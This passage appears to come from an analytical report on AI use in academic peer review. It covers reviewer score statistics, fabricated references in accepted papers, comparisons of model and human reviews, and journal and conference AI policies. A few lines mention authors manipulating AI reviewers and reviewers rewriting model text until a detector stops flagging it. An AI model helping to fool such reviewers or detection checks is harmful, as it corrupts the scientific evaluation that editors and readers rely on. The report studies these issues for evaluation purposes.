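Studies of AI-assisted reviewing have no second committee to compare with, so they need another stand-in for quality. A simple option is to set aside one human review of each paper, sort the papers by its score, and examine how the other reviews' scores vary with it. In the worked example, a single review correlates with quality at only 0.57, so the papers that one reviewer disliked include many decent ones. This noise makes the comparison between human and AI-assisted reviews less precise but doesn't favour either.

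Comparing scores with a held-out human review favours human reviewers over models when people share blind spots. If people tend to overlook a kind of error and a model catches it, the model's low score will look like a mistake.

The final decision draws on several opinions, including the reviews being tested. A review can therefore match the decision because it was right or because it persuaded the area chair.

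Later citations do not depend directly on what the reviewers thought, though acceptance itself brings readers to a paper. Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations of NeurIPS 2014 submissions seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, average scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than at ranking good ones.

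Some of that difference arises because accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores and citations were related in the same way in both groups, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to roughly 0.15 among accepted ones, which is still about two standard errors above the observed value. Citations also measure attention more than truth, since researchers cite wrong papers too. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

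Replication, which means repeating a study to see whether its result holds, is closer to a test of truth. But it can cost as much as the original study, and researchers seldom choose the studies they repeat at random. Testing with known errors, whether researchers planted them or someone found them later, is cheaper and doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it doesn't measure originality or importance.

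### Kinder to weak papers

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* sorted ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers by the score of one randomly chosen human review, then compared the remaining human reviews with the AI-assisted ones. Where the score of that review was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. The gap was close to zero for medium and strong papers. Because the leniency varies with paper quality, a conference could not cancel the average of about 0.25 points by moving its cut-off.

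By a rough calculation, this would lower coupling from 0.77 to 0.74 if one of three reviewers scored this way, and to 0.65 if all three did. The calculation assumes that human reviewers behave as in the worked example, rescaled to the spread of ICLR scores, so their scores for the weakest and strongest groups should differ by about 1.6 points. If the difference were 0.45 points smaller, the slope would be about 0.5 instead of 0.7. The calculation keeps the error the same.

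That calculation assumes that AI caused the whole gap, but the doubts about the average leniency apply here too. The word-rate method tends to mistake praise for a sign of AI use, which could even produce a gap only among weak papers. An unusually kind human review of a weak paper contains more praise than other reviews of weak papers, so the method is more likely to count it as AI-assisted, whereas praise is normal in reviews of strong papers.

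A change in what reviewers discuss could weaken the link between scores and quality. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* found that since language models appeared, reviews have focused more on surface clarity and less on whether others could replicate the work. A reviewer who asks less about replication has less reason to mark down a fluent paper with thin methods.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* also used the held-out scores to measure how often reviews matched the final decision. Human reviews matched 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted reviews 73.8%. A review matched if it gave an accepted paper more than 5 points or a rejected paper 5 or fewer.

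| Score of the held-out human review | Human reviews that matched | Human lead over AI-assisted reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 80.8% | 7.3 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 5.5 |
| 6 | 76.0% | 1.1 |
| 8 | 78.8% | −0.4 |
| 10 | 79.9% | 5.3 |
| All papers | 77.7% | 3.9 |

The match rates look high because ICLR rejects most papers. About 68% of the reviews in the data were of papers the conference did not accept, so a reviewer who rejected every paper would have matched the conference's decision about 68% of the time. Human reviews matched about nine percentage points more often than that, and AI-assisted reviews about five.

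Apart from the few papers that the held-out reviewer scored 10, the gap in match rate between human and AI-assisted reviews is widest for papers that reviewer scored 1 or 3. This fits the leniency towards weak papers. But scoring all papers higher also lowers the match rate, without affecting how closely scores follow quality, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of scores.

### A model that gave nearly everything a 6 or 7

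To separate the model's own scoring from that of reviewers who use it, the researchers had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 ICLR 2025 papers. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of the held-out reviewer's score, and nearly always reported a confidence of 4. This helped weak papers most, since the model gave passing scores to many papers that human reviewers would have rejected. Scores in AI-assisted reviews followed the held-out scores much more closely, so reviewers were evidently not just copying scores like these.

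GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is now several generations old. The researchers chose it over GPT-5 because the newer model might have seen the real reviews in training. Language models don't always compress scores this severely. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026), a test of the author's own reviewing product, found that scores from OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of 0.60 with reviewers' ratings of 100 ICLR 2026 papers.

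All these results are somewhat circular because they define quality by human scores or decisions. If reviewers marked down a sound paper for lack of novelty and GPT-4o gave it a 7, the test counts the 7 as a failure. The test also could not show whether GPT-4o's choice between 6 and 7 followed some merit that people overlook. The evidence against GPT-4o is that its average score hardly rose as the human scores did. The narrow range of its scores does not prove that they were uninformative, because a reviewer who gave a 7 to the better half of papers and a 6 to the rest would rank them fairly well.

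### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Language models asked for references sometimes invent them, combining the names of real researchers with a plausible title and venue. Whether a cited work exists is not a matter of opinion, so a fabricated reference in an accepted paper is evidence that a false statement got through review.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 references whose titles it could not match, and 16 people checked these by hand over about a month. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference was between 0.76% and 0.96% each year from 2020 to 2022, and 1.61% in 2025.

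The earlier rate shows how many bad references people produce without ChatGPT. The same wrong title for a real paper appeared in 16 papers, possibly because OpenReview's citation button supplied it. By this count, only about 0.7 of the 1.61 points are new.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the proceedings of four supercomputing conferences from 2021, before chatbots arrived, and 2025. Ignoring small errors, it found no references with untraceable or substantially reworded titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers (3.7%). All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the papers acknowledged using AI for references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found the same timing in computing education, where every confirmed case was in the newest papers.

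Estimates of the share of accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with fabricated references vary widely. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about 5% had at least two references that were probably fabricated, either because the work did not exist or because the author list was substantially wrong. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the detector company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, or 1.1%.

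| Accepted papers | Source | What the share counts | Before 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight AI and security conferences | Xu and colleagues | Papers with an invalid reference, human slips included | 0.76–0.96% | 1.61% |
| Four supercomputing conferences | Bienz and colleagues | Papers with an untraceable or reworded title | 0% (2021) | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS | Russinovich and colleagues | Papers with two or more probable fabrications | No figure | About 5% |
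| NeurIPS | GPTZero's count | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | No figure | 1.1% |

The scholarly count for NeurIPS is better than the vendor's because its definition is explicit and its software is public. But it relies on automated checking, and small error rates add up over a long bibliography. If a tool wrongly flagged one in 200 genuine references, 2.6% of papers with 50 genuine references would have two or more flags. Russinovich and colleagues reduced this risk by searching the web again for unresolved references. Their figure is best read as an estimate of several percent.

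İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, shows how badly an automated count of fabricated citations can fail. His first version reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. When he read the bibliographies from source files instead of PDFs, he found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. The PDF software had garbled identifiers, and none of the references flagged in the first version was fabricated. The software had also extracted no references from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so rates per reference and rates per paper can give very different impressions.

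The share of accepted papers with fabricated references at ICLR 2026 is not comparable with the share at NeurIPS 2025, because ICLR's organisers desk-rejected all papers with confirmed fabrications. They screened references automatically and had at least three people review every flagged paper, since the software also flagged genuine works, such as papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated. A low rate among ICLR's accepted papers would therefore reflect that screening and would not show that reviewers had noticed the fabrications.

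Before ICLR 2026 made its decisions, GPTZero scanned 300 submissions and listed 50 with a fabricated reference. Some of the 50 had average ratings of 8 out of 10, which suggests that a fabricated reference did little to lower a score. The count comes from a company that sells detection software and does not explain how it chose the 300 submissions.

Reviewers' own accounts support that reading. Of the 30 reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Checking 50 references is a lot to ask of an unpaid reviewer with five papers. Even so, reviewers at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics spotted many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected the papers that cited them. A final check of the accepted papers still found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature.

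Journals also show little sign of filtering out fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references and estimated how many were fabricated from the rise in the rate of unmatched references since language models appeared, which excludes ordinary errors and gaps in the databases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives that study's 2025 estimates by archive as 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed journal articles, and 0.21% in bioRxiv, whose preprints need no review. The two collections differ in authors and fields, so this comparison is only suggestive.

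Fabricated references could have become more common in accepted papers without reviewers becoming less careful. Suppose reviewers have always caught a fifth of the papers that contain them. If such papers grow from 0.1% to 5% of submissions, they also grow from 0.08% to about 4% of accepted papers. The rise comes from how authors use AI, and it exposes a gap in checking that was probably there before.

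A fabricated reference does not show that a paper's results are wrong. An author may have run a sound experiment and let a chatbot fill in the bibliography. Fortune (2026) notes that under academic norms a single fabricated citation would in principle justify rejection, but such a rejection would be a judgement about the author's care and honesty. Readers can reasonably trust the rest of such a paper less, though nobody has measured how much less.

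A stricter test of whether scores follow quality would compare the scores of submissions with and without confirmed fabrications, within the same research area and before any screening. If the two groups scored alike, reviewers would be missing this kind of falsehood. Comparing the scores that reviewers with and without AI assistance gave the same flawed papers would then show whether AI makes them more or less likely to miss it.

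## How accurate AI-written reviews are, and how much they repeat each other

Truth-coupling would rise if AI-written reviews judged papers better than the reviews they replaced. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did not judge them better, and gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or 7. Newer models are much stronger, but studies comparing their reviews with those of human experts have conflicting results. Even an accurate model could be a poor substitute for a panel of reviewers, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

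### Claude Opus 4.8 against 134 paid reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. The sample covers every eligible draft from 2019 to 2026, with 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

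Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared pairs of reviews of the same manuscript and picked the better one. King and Worthington showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it picked the same review both times.

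With web search, the AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, the choice depended on the order of the reviews. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas, such as methods and use of sources. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in every area.

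A language model that judges reviews may favour long ones and text that resembles its own. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests. In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 judged the reviews without seeing the manuscripts. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when GPT-5.5 could check the reviews against the manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

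Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, preferred the AI-written review in 26 of 30 comparisons. It is therefore unlikely that only AI judges prefer such reviews. However, the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism was clear and specific but not whether it was right.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays further objections that a language model drew up the areas for comparison, that the editors may not have known the papers' fields, and that nearly all the papers were quantitative. King and Worthington, however, describe a broader sample that includes purely qualitative studies. Most of the papers came from the social sciences, so the result may not hold for laboratory work.

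The study's best evidence on accuracy is its count of incorrect claims, which does not depend on the areas chosen. A claim counted as incorrect if the manuscript contained evidence against it. By this standard, 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews (5.5%) found the claim incorrect, compared with 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found similar error rates for AI reviews by related models. In that study, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses that two versions of Claude Opus had listed for 30 machine-learning papers. It found that the papers' text contradicted 5% of those from Opus 5.5 and 8% of those from Opus 4.6.

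A vague or trivial review can have a low error rate, since nobody can refute a remark like "the theory could go deeper". Suppose a paper's data cannot support its main conclusion. One reviewer makes eight accurate remarks about wording and missing citations but overlooks the problem. Another makes five remarks, of which one is wrong and another identifies the problem. The first review has an error rate of 0% and the second 20%, but the second is far more useful to the editor.

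King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews. They also did not study decisions to accept or reject, and rapidPeer's reviewers are instructed not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. Truth-coupling concerns verdicts, so the study bears on it only indirectly. It shows that a strong model can write specific, mostly accurate criticism, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good verdict.

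### Expert ratings of single criticisms

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

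The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all released in late 2025. On a combined measure of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated humans' score. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, whereas King and Worthington found the opposite. But the models' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

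Part of the models' advantage may come from the set-up. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, whereas the human reviews contained 8.8 on average. A reviewer who lists everything, including typos, will have a lower share of significant points than one who lists only the best five. AI tools that listed more criticisms also had lower precision. On the team's benchmark, its own tool reached 95.5% precision with 4.7 criticisms per paper, while two other tools had less than 60% with 11.1 and 18.6.

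AI reviewers compare less favourably with humans on whole reviews. The project page from CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. With three human reviewers per paper, a fourth of the same ability would come top about 25% of the time and beat the lowest-rated one about 75% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human much more often than such a reviewer would, but it was still the worst on about a quarter of the papers. Claude Opus 4.5 (32.1%) and Gemini 3 Pro (30.3%) matched or beat the best human only slightly more often than an average reviewer would.

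The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that human reviewers did not share. Three of them explained most of the incorrect criticisms: the models did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated minor issues. All 82 papers had been good enough to publish, so the study could not test how well the models recognise papers that deserve rejection.

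### Comparisons that point both ways

King and Worthington cite two journal studies from 2026 with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and preferred those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the human ones on five of seven criteria. Each of these AI products has versions that differ greatly in ability, so the choice of version alone could explain the conflict.

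Length also affects the results. GPT-5, released in August 2025, wrote reviews averaging 3,447 words for the ICLR 2026 papers that Fichtl and colleagues tested, while the human reviews averaged 454. It covered 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had found, while a human review covered 27% of those found by the paper's other human reviewers. When the researchers allowed each review the same number of weaknesses, the gap nearly disappeared. GPT-5 covered 46% of the concerns classed as essential but only 12% of the minor ones.

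Few of these studies examine whether a model ranks papers well, which matters most for truth-coupling. Guo tested this on ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference made its decisions. Each model estimated a paper's percentile among all submissions. Guo then compared the models' estimates, and one human reviewer's rating, with the average rating of two other human reviewers.

| Model | Papers | Model's correlation with two humans | Third human's correlation with the same two |
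|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

All three models predicted the human ratings better than another human did, but the differences could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals just include zero (for Opus 5.5, −0.01 to +0.42). Doing better than another human is also a low standard, because across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.20.

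The percentiles contained information that the models' ratings lacked. The twenty models Guo tested gave a 2 or a 3 on ICLR's four-point scale in 473 of 475 reviews, whereas human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. Guo also calculated the chance that a model would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one, using papers that ICLR 2026 had already decided on. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 0.49 with ratings, which is no better than chance, and 0.66 with percentiles.

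Agreement with human reviewers also varies between models. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) measured it on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Human reviewers of ICLR papers scored 0.34, GPT-5 scored 0.36, and DeepSeek-V3, an older open model, scored 0.14. The papers dated from 2021 to 2025, so the models may have seen some of the published reviews in training.

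### What a planted error can show

None of these comparisons measures how often reviewers catch serious flaws, because the researchers did not know beforehand which papers had them. They could measure this by planting an error, such as a wrong step in a proof, in some copies of a paper and sending the altered and intact copies to different reviewers.

Comparing human and model reviewers requires measuring how much an error lowers their scores, as well as how often they mention it. For example, if human reviewers spot an error 20% of the time and then lower their score by 3 points, their average score falls by 0.6 points. If a model spots it 60% of the time but then lowers its score by only 0.5, its average falls by 0.3. The human scores then depend more on whether the paper is right, even though the model finds three times as many errors. This is a realistic worry, because GPT-6.1 Sol rated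 23 of the 24 papers in Guo's main sample a 2, and a model that gives nearly all papers the same score hardly reacts to a flaw.

A longer list of weaknesses also has more chances to include the planted one, and Claude Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A fair test would therefore count how often each reviewer raises the same objection to the intact copy of the paper, where it is a false alarm.

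Models have another advantage in such a test if the paper is already public, because a model that has memorised the original could detect the change without following the argument. When Guo gave Opus 5.5 only the titles of decided papers, it named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it recognised, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected. Guo cites an error-detection study by Alharbi that avoids this problem by using papers newer than the models' training data.

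### The same paper, reviewed twice

If a model gives the same paper different scores in repeated reviews, its scores depend partly on chance. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in October 2026 by having AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the share was in the low thirties.

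Voss treats this as a serious failure, but ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If each run had a 94.5% chance of giving a paper its usual score, all ten would agree about 57% of the time, and any two about 89% of the time. At the other extreme, 56.5% of papers might always get the same score, while each of the rest is equally likely to get either of two scores on any run. Two runs would then agree about 78% of the time.

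Depending on the model, all ten scores were also within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. If a model gave two adjacent scores equally often, their standard deviation would be 0.5 points, a third of the 1.5 points assumed earlier for human reviewers scoring the same ICLR paper. A single model is therefore more consistent with itself than human reviewers are with one another, but its scores can still be inaccurate.

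Replacing a model with a newer version changes its scores far more than rerunning the same version. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 82% of the papers in Guo's main sample a favourable rating (3 or 4). Opus 5.5, released that September, gave 12% of them a favourable rating. Human reviewers rated the same papers favourably in 31% of their reviews. In a larger test with 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated favourably fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions, and no paper moved from unfavourable to favourable.

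Most of this change is in how generously the two versions score, because they ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. A conference that used only one version could adjust its cut-off. But reviewers who choose their own chatbots will use different versions, so a paper's score will depend partly on which one its reviewer used. Differences between companies' models have the same effect. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four of them rated 80% to 99% of the papers weak accept or higher, and the other two only 7% to 17%.

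### Reviewers who find the same problems

Editors ask several people to review a paper because each may notice something the others miss. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that AI reviewers vary less, with pairs overlapping in 21.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers.

The 3.1% figure for human reviewers looks inconsistent with another figure in the same study, that one human reviewer raised 25.8% of another's criticisms. The two are consistent if 3.1% is the chance that a single criticism from one review matches a single criticism from the other. With 8.8 criticisms in the other review, the chance of at least one match is then 1 − 0.969^8.8, or about 24%. The same calculation for AI reviews, with 4.2 criticisms and a 21% chance, gives about 63%, so more than half of one model's criticisms of a paper would also appear in another model's review. The limit of five criticisms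 probably raises this figure, because it leads each model to choose the most obvious problems.

A single AI reviewer still adds to a human panel, since no human reviewer raised about a quarter of its criticisms. It also raised 27.1% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human did. Repetition among AI reviews becomes a problem when several reviewers of the same paper use models.

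Real reviews show signs of this. Liang and colleagues had already found more AI text in reviews that resembled the paper's other reviews, but their measure could not separate shared wording from shared criticism. Gusev therefore had a language model list the problems that each review raised, and calculated

overlap = problems raised in both reviews ÷ problems in the shorter list

At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and two are the same, the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. A third review added an average of 6.12 new problems to those raised by two others in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027, although reviews did not list fewer problems in 2027.

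AI use explains some of the rise in overlap, but probably not all of it. Among reviews of the same paper, two that the detector MELD flagged as AI text overlapped more than two it did not flag, by 4.5 points at ICLR in 2026 and 2027 and 5.4 points across five groups of journals. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Reviewers who took their criticisms from a chatbot but wrote in their own words could have caused that increase.

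Gusev tested two other explanations for the gap between flagged and unflagged pairs. The first was that the language model might match reviews more easily when they share a style. He had another set of old human reviews polished or rewritten without changing their substance, and overlap rose by less than one point. The second was that MELD might flag people who make common criticisms. He ran the same comparison on ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 and found gaps between −3.3 and 0.2 points, so high detector scores were not associated with greater overlap before ChatGPT.

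Models may also direct reviewers to the same parts of a paper. Gusev cites research by Ghosh and colleagues in which AI reviewers drew more than half of their criticisms from the appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms drawn from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Emphasis also shifted at *Organization Science*, where AI-generated reviews covered fewer topics.

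Reviews can overlap because the reviewers are right, as when all of them find a paper's one fatal flaw. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement between AI reviewers as a "hivemind effect", but agreement makes verdicts worse only when the reviewers share errors, and the size of that effect can be calculated.

### The price of shared errors

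Averaging several scores works because one reviewer's error partly cancels another's. Suppose each of n reviewers makes an error with variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², which gives

error variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

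With independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging three reviews reduces the variance to σ²/3. With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls only to σ²(1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 3 = 2σ²/3, the same as with 1.5 independent reviews. In general, n correlated reviews are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, even a hundred reviews are equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

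More accurate reviewers can make up for correlated errors. The average score of three reviewers with error correlation ρ = 0.5 is as accurate as that of three independent reviewers if 2s²/3 = σ²/3, where s² is the error variance of each correlated reviewer and σ² is that of each independent one. The correlated reviewers' error variance must therefore be half as large, which means a standard deviation about 29% smaller.

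The table applies this to the earlier example, where the slope is 0.7 and human errors are independent with a variance of 1. It assumes that AI reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and are uncorrelated with human errors.

| AI reviews out of three | Coupling if AI errors are as large as human ones | Coupling if AI error variance is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
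| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Replacing one of three human reviews with an AI review that has half the error variance makes the panel more accurate, but replacing all three gives no improvement. The advantage of a mixed panel depends on the assumption that models and people make unrelated errors. It would be smaller if, for example, both preferred fluent prose.

### How strongly models' errors are related

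Two models' scores can correlate because both follow the quality of the papers, so the correlation between scores is not the correlation between errors. If each model's scores correlate with quality at c, and with the other model's scores at r, then

ρ = (r − c²) ÷ (1 − c²)

Nobody knows c, but 0.6 is a reasonable value for illustration. In Guo's tests, two runs of the same version of Claude Opus correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, depending on the version. That would put the error correlation ρ at 0.80 to 0.91, so three reviews from the same model would be worth between 1.1 and 1.2 independent ones. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 correlated with each other at 0.73, which would give a ρ of about 0.58. Correlations among the six reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, and the highest would give a ρ of 0.47. Mixing models from different companies therefore helps, although some of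 the low correlations may only mean that one of the models was a poor judge.

*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) gives further evidence that asking the same model repeatedly adds little. It compared single answers with the majority of ten answers from the same model on two tasks that involved judging published papers. The majority answer was more accurate in 6 of 32 configurations on one task and 8 of 32 on the other, and the mean gain was below 0.003 on both.

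In a December 2026 study described in Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), Wei and colleagues had eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. If each model were as accurate as one person, the formula would put ρ between 0.24 and 0.33. If each were worth 1.5 people, ρ would be between 0.43 and 0.57, close to the value in the worked example.

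The eight reviews combined also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, so using more models does not catch every problem that humans find. This figure doesn't show that the human reviews were better, because the models received no credit for problems that only they had found.

Letting the models read one another's reviews moved their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings, so an area chair might mistake the result for a stronger consensus. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. A paper that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the others.

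Wei and colleagues also had nine AI systems read the reviews of each paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. For one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection after reading the human ones. Some difference was likely in any case, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. The comparison cannot show which decisions were right.

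## What journals and conferences can do, and what has worked

Journals and conferences have had to set rules on AI before anyone knew whether it makes reviewers' verdicts better or worse. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules that 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals give their reviewers.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | 13 | 28 |
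| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| The venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |

Conferences that allow some AI use mostly allow it for help with language. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some use, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. This protects the authors' unpublished work, but it still lets reviewers paste their own drafts into a chatbot, and it does little to make verdicts more accurate. How much a rule helps evaluation depends on whether organisers can enforce it, how much it burdens reviewers who follow it, and how it affects the link between verdicts and the truth of a paper's claims.

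### Banning AI

ICML banned AI for all reviewers in 2025, and the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV did so in 2026. Detectors are better suited to enforcing a ban than a looser rule, because under a ban all AI text is a violation, and the best detectors almost never flag unaided human writing. But they miss most careful AI polishing and cannot catch a reviewer who asks a model for criticisms and rewrites them in their own words.

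Saha and colleagues expect enforcement to catch careless reviewers but lead determined ones to disguise their use of AI. In their tests, Pangram seldom labelled text "Human" after a single pass through a disguising tool, but a determined reviewer could check the result with a detector and keep rewriting until it passed.

ICML's random assignment of rules in 2026 showed that a ban reduces AI text but does not eliminate it. Reviewers who obey a ban spend time that a model would have saved them, while those who ignore it are rarely caught.

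A ban could make review scores track the truth about papers more closely or less closely. Among reviewers whom ICML allowed limited AI help, 40.7% told Kim and colleagues that they had used a model to check technical correctness, such as the mathematics or the experiments. A ban would stop models from catching any errors that reviewers miss, but it would also prevent some of the damage done when reviewers adopt a model's poor judgement. The ICML trial found almost no difference in average scores, but averages don't show which papers scored high.

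Some people would keep a ban even if AI improved the verdicts. Of the ICML reviewers who had not used a model and explained why, 11.8% objected to AI in peer review no matter how capable it became. Among area chairs, the share was 22.0%.

### Allowing polishing only

AAAI lets reviewers use tools to improve the wording of a review but not to generate its content. University of Warwick's *Reviewer Guidelines* for AAMAS 2027, a conference on autonomous agents, allow the same help but bar reviewers from putting any part of a submission into an AI system.

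Detectors cannot enforce this distinction because it depends on where a criticism came from, and a detector analyzes only the wording. For example, a reviewer may write "only three runs, could be luck" and have a model turn it into a formal sentence, but a model that has read the paper may produce the same sentence without the reviewer's note. If the final texts are identical, no detector can tell which one began as the reviewer's own criticism.

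Pangram labelled about 3% of carefully polished reviews "AI", and Saha and colleagues found similar problems with other kinds of permitted help. To imitate reviewers who write in their own language, they used different services to translate human reviews from English into German, Chinese or Japanese and back. Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results "AI" in every case. When they asked a model to polish reviews in British English, with short sentences and no semicolons or em-dashes, the rate was 2.4%. At a rate of 1%, a conference with 37,500 such reviews would make 375 false accusations.

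A rule can still influence reviewers when organisers can prove few violations. Most ICML reviewers who avoided AI gave the conference's policy as a reason, though some may have obeyed for fear of being caught, since the hidden mark was public for almost the whole review period. There is weaker evidence that reviewers follow a rule allowing only some uses of AI. Under ICML's permissive rule, which allowed help with understanding papers and polishing, 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one use that it explicitly forbade. 24.2% had asked a model for feedback or questions to raise, and 14.8% for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. ICML had no group of reviewers free to use AI as they liked, so nobody knows how many more would have used it in these forbidden ways without the rule.

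The harm from a false accusation depends on the penalty. AAMAS may ask reviewers to revise reviews that look AI-generated or have too little basis in the submission. A wrongly suspected reviewer loses an hour, and the request is reasonable if the review is vague, whoever wrote it. A 3% error rate is tolerable for requesting a revision, but not for rejecting the reviewer's own papers.

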